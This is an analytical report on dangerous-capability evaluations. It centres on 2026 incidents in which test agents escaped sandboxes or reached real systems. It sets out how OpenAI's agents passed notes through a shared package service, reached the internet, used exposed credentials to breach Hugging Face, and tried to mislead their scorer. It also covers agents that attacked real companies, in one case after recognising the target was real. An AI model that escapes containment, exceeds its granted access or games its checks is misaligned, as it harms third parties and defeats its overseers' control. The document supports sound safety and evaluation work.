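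Scoring partial progress helps reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues found that models were less able to resist training on tasks with several separate tests than on multiple-choice questions, because different attempts passed different tests, so training had partial successes to reinforce. Long agent tasks often divide into steps that a program can check, so evaluators can reward each completed step even if the agent never finishes the task.

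## The 2026 incidents in which test agents reached real systems

Evaluators can also misjudge an agent because they are wrong about its surroundings. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed four cases in which agents under test reached real systems outside the test. Only the first was planned, so evaluators can't estimate reliable rates from these cases, but they can compare what they thought an agent could reach with what it did reach.

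| Test | What evaluators thought the agent could reach | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed in April | a few chosen online services | the open internet, a researcher's inbox, several public websites |
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed on 20 July | Slack, to post its results | GitHub, a public site for sharing code |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, disclosed on 21 July | a target program and a service for installing software | other agents, the internet, Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's own research systems |
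| Anthropic's hacking tests, disclosed on 30 July | a simulated network | the internet and the systems of three organisations |

### An escape that the testers requested

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*, testers instructed an earlier version of the model to get round the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher. Futurism reports that the agent reached the internet through a system that was supposed to connect only to a few predetermined services. The researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the agent also posted about what it had done on several obscure public websites.

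The email is evidence of capability, because the agent was following instructions, while the posts are evidence of propensity. As in SandboxEscapeBench, the agent's success in getting out does not show that it would have tried unprompted. But it did show, three months before the Hugging Face incident, that connecting an agent to a few services can give it access to the whole internet.

### A sandbox that had stopped earlier models

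OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, it had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the agent to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions, which say to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work.

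Earlier models had met the same restriction and given up on submitting. The sandbox had looked sound partly because those models were less persistent. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing evaluations had missed failures of this kind. A sandbox that has held so far may still fail against a different agent or a longer attempt.

### From a package service to Hugging Face

The most serious case began with *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a hacking test of 898 tasks based on weaknesses in real software. In each task, the agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to turn that weakness into a working attack. It then submits a flag that it should be able to read only after breaking in.

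In July 2026, OpenAI used these tasks to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not intend to release. It switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, since they would have hidden the models' ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, examine the incident from inside the company.

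OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the others. But the agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted, and they all shared it. The agents got from there to Hugging Face in four steps:

1. They used the package service to leave notes for one another.
2. They reached the internet through the same service.
3. On the internet, they found credentials that people had left exposed.
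4. They used these credentials, and weaknesses they discovered, to enter Hugging Face's servers.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Agents also gained control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. That activity set off an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

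The list of granted tools included the package service but not what agents could reach through it. Evaluators could have foreseen the first step by asking what all the agents could write to. According to OpenAI, when agents began exchanging notes in May, they exploited no vulnerability and used only the access the company had given them. The second step was harder to foresee because it relied on flaws that nobody had known about. The crude method that Miller describes, which assumes that every program passes on whatever it can, would still have revealed this route because the package service had internet access.

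OpenAI also had direct evidence that its understanding of the situation was wrong. An internal team had noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. Security staff found the notes again in late June and decided that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known route to administrator access, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the notes or understand their significance.

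### Why agents looked elsewhere

The agents that looked beyond their sandbox were mostly stuck on their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. These tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed in their notes, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. This is probably partly because agents stop once they solve a task, so only those that can't solve theirs have time to look around.

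Many of the tasks may have no proper solution. Wang and colleagues did not have a working attack for every task, and they warned that some of the weaknesses may be impossible to exploit. Wijk and colleagues report the designers' estimate that this is true of about 30% to 40% of the target programs. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. If the estimate is right, models must have found another way to get correct answers to at least 70 tasks that can't be solved as intended. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this, because it checked only whether the flag was correct.

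OpenAI found that the share of agents that joined the unintended exchange of notes rose with reasoning effort. It let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. An evaluator who tested the sandbox with only short attempts might have missed this behavior.

Training had probably encouraged the behaviour too. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model, and found that agents probed the infrastructure around them more often as the run went on. Training sometimes rewarded this probing. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it, and was rewarded for the copy. A sandbox that contains a model early in training may therefore fail to contain the same model later.

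The harness also had a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the harness and standing instructions from its coding product Codex could reduce this rate to less than 1% of what it was under the simpler instructions OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI does not give the original rate. If it was one run in ten, the new rate would be below one in a thousand, but 20,000 runs could still include almost 20 compromises. The instructions reduce the model's propensity to compromise other systems but do not remove any of its skill, so the result should not lower estimates of what the model could reach.

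### Separate runs that became one

OpenAI meant each run to be a separate measurement, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the shared notes, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the notes. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active in the notes during the attack took part in it.

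Few agents found the notes, but most of those present during the attack acted on them. Engländer and colleagues' agents, by contrast, usually saw the planted solutions but ignored them. One difference is that the notes contained requests and explanations of why the finds were useful, while the planted solutions contained neither.

One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them, so the other agents did not need to search for any. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

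The limits on single runs stopped working. In one case, an agent with an impossible task passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, so work on the task continued beyond what the first agent's budget allowed. What agents discovered also remained available after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained control of the package service using keys that earlier agents had left there.

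These runs were not independent, so they provide much less evidence about a single agent than the same number of independent runs would. They may be better evidence about what a determined attacker with many agents could do.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes a few that did so after reading the notes and recognising the activity as hacking. Their refusals are evidence about propensity, but they did little to reduce what the group could reach, since any willing agent could take over the work.

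### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The seven questions they had agreed to answer did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

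The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning. They estimate that these cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. But OpenAI had selected most of the runs because the agents had used that board, so the investigators could not compare them with the many agents that never did. They also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They therefore could not repeat a run with one condition changed, the best way to find out what caused the behaviour.

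The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI but took no payment. Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they point out.

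The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable part of the report, because they come largely from stored messages that the investigators could match to runs. The agents' motives are less certain. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the correct flag for any task. Much of the agents' joint work was on ways to mislead the scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained the flag.

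### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 hacking-test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how likely Claude is to attack real systems, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working connection.

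In all six runs, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither company knew about the connection until the review in July.

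- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, a company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further.
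- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Claude used only basic techniques, but the second incident shows how far an agent can get by obtaining one affordance after another. To publish the package, it needed an account, and to open the account, it needed an email address. The email address seemed to require a phone number, and Claude tried several ways to get money for one. When they all failed, it found a free email provider that would accept it. Like the office assistant in the worked example, it could open an account but could not pay for anything.

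The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on, reasoning in two that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but cautions that three incidents on different tasks are not a controlled comparison.

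### Why this was not an escape

An agent escapes when it overcomes a barrier meant to contain it. In Anthropic's tests, the models could reach the internet from the start. Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, noting that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" the test.

In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, internet access was part of the OpenAI agents' reachable capability, because they had to find and exploit a flaw to get it. In Anthropic's tests, internet access was already part of Claude's contextual capability, and the evaluators had recorded it wrongly. The OpenAI incident is therefore strong evidence that the agents can break out of a sandbox. Anthropic's incidents are hardly any evidence of that, but they do show that Claude could break into real, poorly protected systems once it was online.

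Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than a failure of alignment, though it concedes that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. It argues that the models acted reasonably on false information they had been given. This is fairly convincing for the early part of each run, because an agent that attacks what it believes to be a simulated company gives little evidence that it would attack a real one. The argument is weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

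### What another route does to a score

Suppose an agent solves a task in the intended way with probability *p*. If it does not, it gets the answer by another route with probability *q*. Its expected score is then

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

If no other route exists, an agent with *p* = 20% scores 20% and one with *p* = 60% scores 60%. If another route works 90% of the time, they score 92% and 96%. The other route inflates both scores and narrows the gap between the agents from 40 percentage points to 4.

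Wang and colleagues measured this effect directly by counting the flags each agent captured, then having other agents judge whether it had used the intended weakness. Each agent had two hours per task.

| Model | Flags captured | Intended weakness used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |
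| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |

A scorer that checked only the flag would credit GPT-5.5 with 75% more tasks. It would also rank GLM-5.1 above Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.7 solved more tasks as intended. The second column may be slightly too high for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, because only a Claude-based judge checked their runs. This judge made two mistakes on 58 human-labelled runs, both times accepting an attack on the wrong weakness.

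A reader needs the second column to judge how serious a particular weakness is, but the first to judge whether an agent can break into a program, since an attacker doesn't care which weakness works. Wang and colleagues regard the unplanned routes as an important sign of capability in themselves. Agents often found a more powerful flaw near the intended one, and a few searched for entirely new flaws after deciding that the intended one was useless.

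A score can also be too low because of how an agent spends its effort. In July, most of the agents using the notes already had the correct flag, which would have earned full marks, but many kept working because they expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI says this extra work did not improve the score. An agent that spends its whole budget breaking into another company and never submits an answer scores zero, the same as one that gives up at the first step, so the test could not record the most dangerous ability the agents showed that week.

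Impossible tasks could help evaluators correct their scores if they knew which tasks these were. Any correct answer to such a task must have come by another route, so the success rate on them estimates *q*. Rearranging the formula gives

*p* = (*S* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

where *S* is the score on the tasks that can be solved. An agent that gives correct answers to 60% of the solvable tasks and 20% of the impossible ones would have a *p* of 50%. The true value is probably higher, because agents search harder for other routes when the intended one is closed. That is also the danger of the method, since being stuck was what led OpenAI's agents to explore.

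A leak from one test can affect the results of others. OpenAI quickly withdrew what its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but people competing on the same benchmark had already seen it, and several record-setting entries built on it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the benchmark. Opus 4.7 found the post, used its ideas and credited it, so part of its result was the work of OpenAI's model.

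## How dangerous-capability evaluations set tool access

Before a dangerous-capability evaluation, somebody has to decide which tools the agent may use. An agent with too few tools may fail at something it could do for a real attacker, while one with too many may do real damage during the test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Companies' published rules for these tests give more detail on getting the best performance out of a model than on which tools to give it.

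### Tools, internet, safeguards and attackers

Which tools an evaluation should give a model depends on the harm in question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for severe risks in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For each area it defines a High level of capability, which calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also calls for them during development. Two of the Critical definitions mention tools. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It can reach that level in biology by completing the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to tools and laboratory equipment. A test in which the model only answers questions could not show either ability.

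Evaluators can leave the internet on, cut it off, or replace it with a closed substitute, such as stored copies of web pages or a private collection of software packages. A live connection is the most realistic, but websites change between runs, and the agent may find a published answer to its task. A stored copy lets the agent look things up and keeps the runs comparable, but it contains only what someone saved in advance, and it can't send a confirmation email or take a payment. The agent may also be able to reach the internet through the machine that serves the substitute, as the agents did through OpenAI's package service.

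Evaluators also choose whether to leave safeguards on. A model may be trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate filters may block them. Evaluators switch both off to find out what the model can do, and leave them on to find out what a customer could get from the finished product. Results without safeguards apply to an attacker who has stolen the model or found a way round its defences. Evaluators can still monitor the agent's network traffic with these safeguards off, and an agent that no longer refuses to hack needs closer monitoring than usual.

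Evaluators also have to decide whose resources the test should imitate. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns novices with a basic technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for known weapons, but its threshold for new ones concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic asks whether the model could replace a specialist whose skills perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. A chat window may be enough to imitate the novice's resources, but evaluators would presumably need specialised software, a good harness and much more time to imitate the team's.

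Both companies compare the model with what people could do at a fixed date in the past. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023. If the comparison group could use the newest public AI instead, each new model would seem to add little, even if the series as a whole had become very dangerous.

### Practice in cybersecurity, biology and AI research

Hacking tests come closest to the real activity because everything happens on computers and evaluators can build the target themselves. SandboxEscapeBench gave models a command line and an internet connection but no search tool, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped in 84% of runs. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its model Astra met the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first model to do so. OpenAI says this describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The system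 is less dangerous if a customer can't connect such tools, and may be more dangerous if an attacker builds better ones.

In biology, the last steps take place in a laboratory, and evaluators don't want an agent to complete them, so they test parts of the process. OpenAI describes testing whether a model gives useful information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of a weapon. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for instance to order materials online. When the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI may commission laboratory studies or bring in experts.

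In biology, evaluators have often been unable to rule out a dangerous capability, as with the models that several companies released with extra safeguards in 2025. This is partly because they test parts of the process separately. A model that does well on every part might still be unable to guide a novice through the whole process, and evaluators can't run the whole process to check.

An agent doing AI research needs code and computers to train models. In its test on training a small language model, for example, OpenAI gave its long-running model only a sandbox and Slack. Several record-setting entries later built on the agent's methods.

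Such a test is still far from measuring what the companies want to know. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic's researchers have a large body of internal code, a lot of computing power and colleagues to work with. A sandbox with one well-defined task leaves out most of that, so a low score may reflect the test's limits more than the model's.

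Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in its policy. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

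### Company rules and the EU code

In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything that the attacker in question could get out of the model. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses, using the model's most capable settings and the best harnesses available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights (the model's learned parameters), it should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

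These are good rules for elicitation, and a good harness normally includes tools, but OpenAI doesn't list a minimum toolset for each area. It does set scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Each score is meaningful only for the toolset it was set for, because an agent that scores 40% with a command line might score 80% if it also has a browser.

Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed tests. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated the model's abilities to be low, and began to track such gaps. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will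 show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead it publishes Risk Reports, in which it presents the evidence and argues for a conclusion. This lets Anthropic change its tests as agents improve, but outsiders who think a test used too few tools have no specific rule to cite when they criticise its argument.

One of Anthropic's thresholds takes access into account. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal it. The same model could therefore meet this threshold in one job but not another.

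Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) connects the code's appendix on evaluations with the aim of minimising weak elicitation and undetected sandbagging. Where it suits the risk and the method, companies that sign must also give evaluation teams the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training data, and earlier test results.

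OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's account of how it meets the code and a Californian law. It repeats that a single result is a lower bound. It also lists running models in sandboxes, with outgoing connections restricted by default, as one of OpenAI's security measures. That month, OpenAI staff noticed that test agents had gained forbidden internet access. A written default is therefore weak evidence of what agents can reach, and evaluators need to test the restriction itself.

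### What outside evaluators may see and do

Companies also let outside organisations test their models, but often with much less access than their own staff have. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that everyone can describe it in the same way. The table shows the parts most relevant to tools and elicitation.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about its tools | Time |
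|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | query it before release, read its reasoning, use a version trained without refusals, switch filters off | its system prompt, permissions, tools and harness in outline | at least 20 business days |
| 2 | also fine-tune it on their own data, change how it samples words, and see the probabilities it assigns | also detailed settings for tools and data connections | at least 20 business days |
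| 3 | also read and change its internal activity, and fine-tune it towards any objective they choose | also the detailed design of the harness | more than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 access for minor updates and models that pose little risk, level 2 for large jumps in capability, and level 3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They match these levels to the code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They think companies could provide level 2 access today. No outside evaluator appears to have had level 3 access to the internals of a closed model.

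The lowest level exceeds some recent practice. Although the code considers four weeks appropriate for most evaluations, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they have already built, but they usually can't adapt a harness to a new model, repeat failed runs or read the records closely. These steps correct most underestimates of capability.

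Evaluators can fine-tune the model only at level 2. Fine-tuning was the most reliable way to recover hidden ability in the experiments on sandbagging, so evaluators at level 1 would have little means of finding out whether a low score reflected sandbagging or a real lack of ability.

The levels specify what evaluators learn about the company's tools and harness, but not whether evaluators may use that tooling to run the model. An outside team that has to build its own harness in four weeks will probably get less out of the model than the company could. At level 3 the team would at least know how the company's harness works, but that is much less useful than having a copy.

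Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and those who can use a version without refusals could misuse it. Providing deep access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, including temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where auditors read documents under supervision. Evaluators can also work through an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the company's servers.

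The companies' own commitments are looser than any of the three levels. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need. The second is when the trust that oversees the company asks for a review. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report and have about 30 days to comment on Anthropic's reasoning. They can ask questions, but the policy does not guarantee them access to the model.

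### Realism against containment

A closed test can't measure abilities that depend on the outside world, such as finding a password someone has left exposed online, opening an account under a false name, or talking a stranger into helping. If the sandbox had blocked OpenAI's agents from reaching the exposed credentials they used in July, the test would have been harmless but would have given a lower estimate of what those agents could do.

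Sharkey and colleagues recognised in 2023 that tests of dangerous capabilities are themselves risky, and compared them with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. For very capable models, they recommended a risk assessment before certain experiments and official certification for the people who run them. They also wanted to control who learns the results, so that auditors could report a dangerous finding to regulators but not necessarily to the developer or the scientific community. To avoid holding back a young field, they wanted these rules to apply only to models considerably larger than those of 2023, as today's leading models surely are.

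Evaluators can recover some realism without opening the sandbox. They can simulate the outside services an agent would need, such as an email provider or a shop. They can also have a person approve each request the agent makes to the internet. Sharkey and colleagues suggest requiring human permission before an advanced agent goes online, spends money, runs code or starts copies of itself. Human approval is safer than an open connection, but it is slow, and a capable agent might mislead the person.

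An easier method is to give the agent what it would otherwise have to find. Suppose an attack requires a password from the internet, and evaluators place a working password for a simulated company inside the sandbox. If the agent then breaks into the company in 30% of runs, its chance of completing the whole attack by that route is at most about 30%, because it might also fail to find a password. Evaluators can therefore assume that it always finds one without underestimating its chance of success. But they can only provide things they think of. In July the agents also used previously unknown flaws, which evaluators can't plant.

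A closed test and an open one can also differ in what the agent believes. Anthropic's agents attacked real companies partly because the prompt described everything as a simulation. Telling agents the truth about their connection would remove that cause, and checking the connection before each run would be even better, and neither step would make the test less realistic.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

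OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI decided to expand its testing and slow the model's development. It also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

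OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which followed on 18 August, cited both Astra and the Hugging Face intrusion as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that the company also paused certain training runs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

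In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and committed to halting further development of any model that did until it had specified adequate safeguards. But in August it was rewriting the framework with a model likely to reach that level already in development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two other models, neither of which OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. Evaluators therefore need strong containment well before a model reaches the threshold they are testing for.

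In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, models stay in sandboxes. A Japanese news report on the plan, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training takes place offline. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

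A stop order that takes effect in 35 seconds is fast enough to matter. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from an intrusion that lasted two to three days, so at the average rate, two or three more events would have occurred before the agents stopped. But in July the long delay came earlier, because OpenAI staff had known about the agents' notes for weeks without stopping the test. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because it does not depend on anyone recognising what the activity means.

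Training without the internet also means that OpenAI will learn less by chance about what its agents can do online, so it will depend more on simulated services and on items planted for the agents to find.

### When a result expires

A test result describes a model with particular tools, but people keep adding tools after the test. A company may connect its model to a browser or a payment service, and users may write their own harness. Sharkey and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine every planned change in a system's affordances before it takes effect, using a risk assessment, a study of possible scenarios and new evaluations.

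Besides new tools, they count release to more people as a change, because it expands a model's affordances by letting it affect more of the world. They therefore want release in stages, with an audit before each. New harnesses count too, as does any change to the safeguards that limit what the system can do. They would also audit the decision to train a model through live interaction with an environment, since such training gives it affordances that a fixed collection of text does not. They recommend new audits for changes to system prompts and to the databases a model searches, because these changes can give it new skills.

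This proposal is broader than current company rules. In OpenAI's July tests, it would have required an audit when the company switched off the models' safeguards and when it gave the agents a shared package service. A competent auditor would probably have asked what else the service was connected to.

| Rules | When the model changes | When its tools change | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | tests every frontier model it plans to release | tests again if a significant change makes the old report inapplicable | none fixed |
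| OpenAI's governance framework | updates its report if further training materially changes capabilities | updates its report if use or integrations in OpenAI's systems materially increase risk | check every six months |
| Anthropic's policy | analyses a model that is significantly more capable or, if internal, significantly riskier | no separate rule for new tools | report every three to six months |
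| Sharkey and colleagues' proposal | audits in proportion to the expected gain in capability | audits every planned change | at each stage of release |

Of the companies' rules, OpenAI's come closest to the proposal. Its examples of a significant change include new features, fine-tuning by customers and the release of a model's weights. It also tests any agent that substantially advances what agents can do, even one only its staff use. An old model with a much better harness could qualify. OpenAI applies the EU code in its governance framework, where an update follows a new assessment of the risk.

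However, the six-monthly check has a loophole, because OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. An unchanged model may still be able to do far more than before, because its reachable capability grows with every service it can use. Whether the check would catch this depends on what OpenAI means by "capabilities". The separate rule about integrations covers OpenAI's own systems but not, for example, a harness that a customer builds.

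Anthropic's rules for when to publish an extra risk analysis are based on models. It publishes one when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. An internal model with new access to sensitive systems might meet the second condition, which is based on risk and not only on capability, but someone would first have to notice that the new access had raised the risk. Anthropic also promises to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, which may reveal some changes in access afterwards.

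None of these companies could test every combination that users create. Zhou and colleagues collected 4,000 public skills, and those alone form almost 8 million pairs. Auditing each change, as Apollo's proposal seems to require, would be impossible at that scale. Developers could instead group tools by what they make possible, such as spending money, running code or contacting strangers, and require a new test when an agent gains a kind of access that earlier tests did not include. This would still miss combinations within a group, and it would not help with open-weight models, whose users can add tools without permission.

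### Can safety margins replace an upper limit?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no amount of dangerous-capability testing can establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance, so a better harness or further training may always reveal more. The paper cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

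A model can also learn during a task. One that narrowly fails each part of an attack might learn the missing skill from something it reads while attempting the whole. Its failures on the parts would then be poor evidence that it can't carry out the whole attack.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, similar to Redwood Research's estimate of the most that people could get out of a model. They think evaluators could realistically outperform amateurs, but doubt that evaluators could outperform a government. The exception does not cover an agent acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

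Developers reply that they don't need an exact upper limit if they leave a safety margin and test often. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This worked as intended with Astra, as stricter controls began on 7 August, before OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the first version of Anthropic's policy relied on a related idea, which Barnett and Thiergart call a safety buffer. Under this approach, the developer looks for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and tests often enough to see them in time.

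Barnett and Thiergart doubt that warning signs will always appear before a dangerous ability does. A model may go from a weak ability to a dangerous one between tests, or a single improvement may produce both at once. Anthropic's experience partly supports this doubt. In 2024 the company conceded that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer its policy described, and that existing techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

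The size of the margin is easy to write down and hard to estimate. Let *C* be the capability that a test measures and *D* the level at which it becomes dangerous. Let *e* be the factor by which better elicitation or new tools could raise the result, and *g* the factor by which capability grows before the next test. The developer is safe until then if

*C* × *e* × *g* < *D*

For example, AISI found a time horizon on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with a small token budget and 14 hours with a large one. An evaluator who used only the small budget would need *e* to be at least 7. If the horizon of a company's best model doubles about every four months, *g* is about 2.8 over six months. Multiplying the two gives about 20, so the evaluator could not rule out a horizon of 40 hours before the next test. An evaluator who used the large budget would also get 40 hours (14 × 2.8), but would have measured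 the factor of 7 instead of guessing it.

Testing every three months would reduce *g* to about 1.7 and the figure to about 24 hours, but it may also raise *e*, because frequent tests can make elicitation worse. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushed work.

Margins and repeated tests can therefore account for steady progress if someone has measured how fast it is. They are much less reliable against a sudden gain from a new tool or harness. The Naptime harness multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by 14 without any change to the model. If a developer had tested the model a week earlier, a rule that required retesting only for a new model or after a set time would not have prompted another test.
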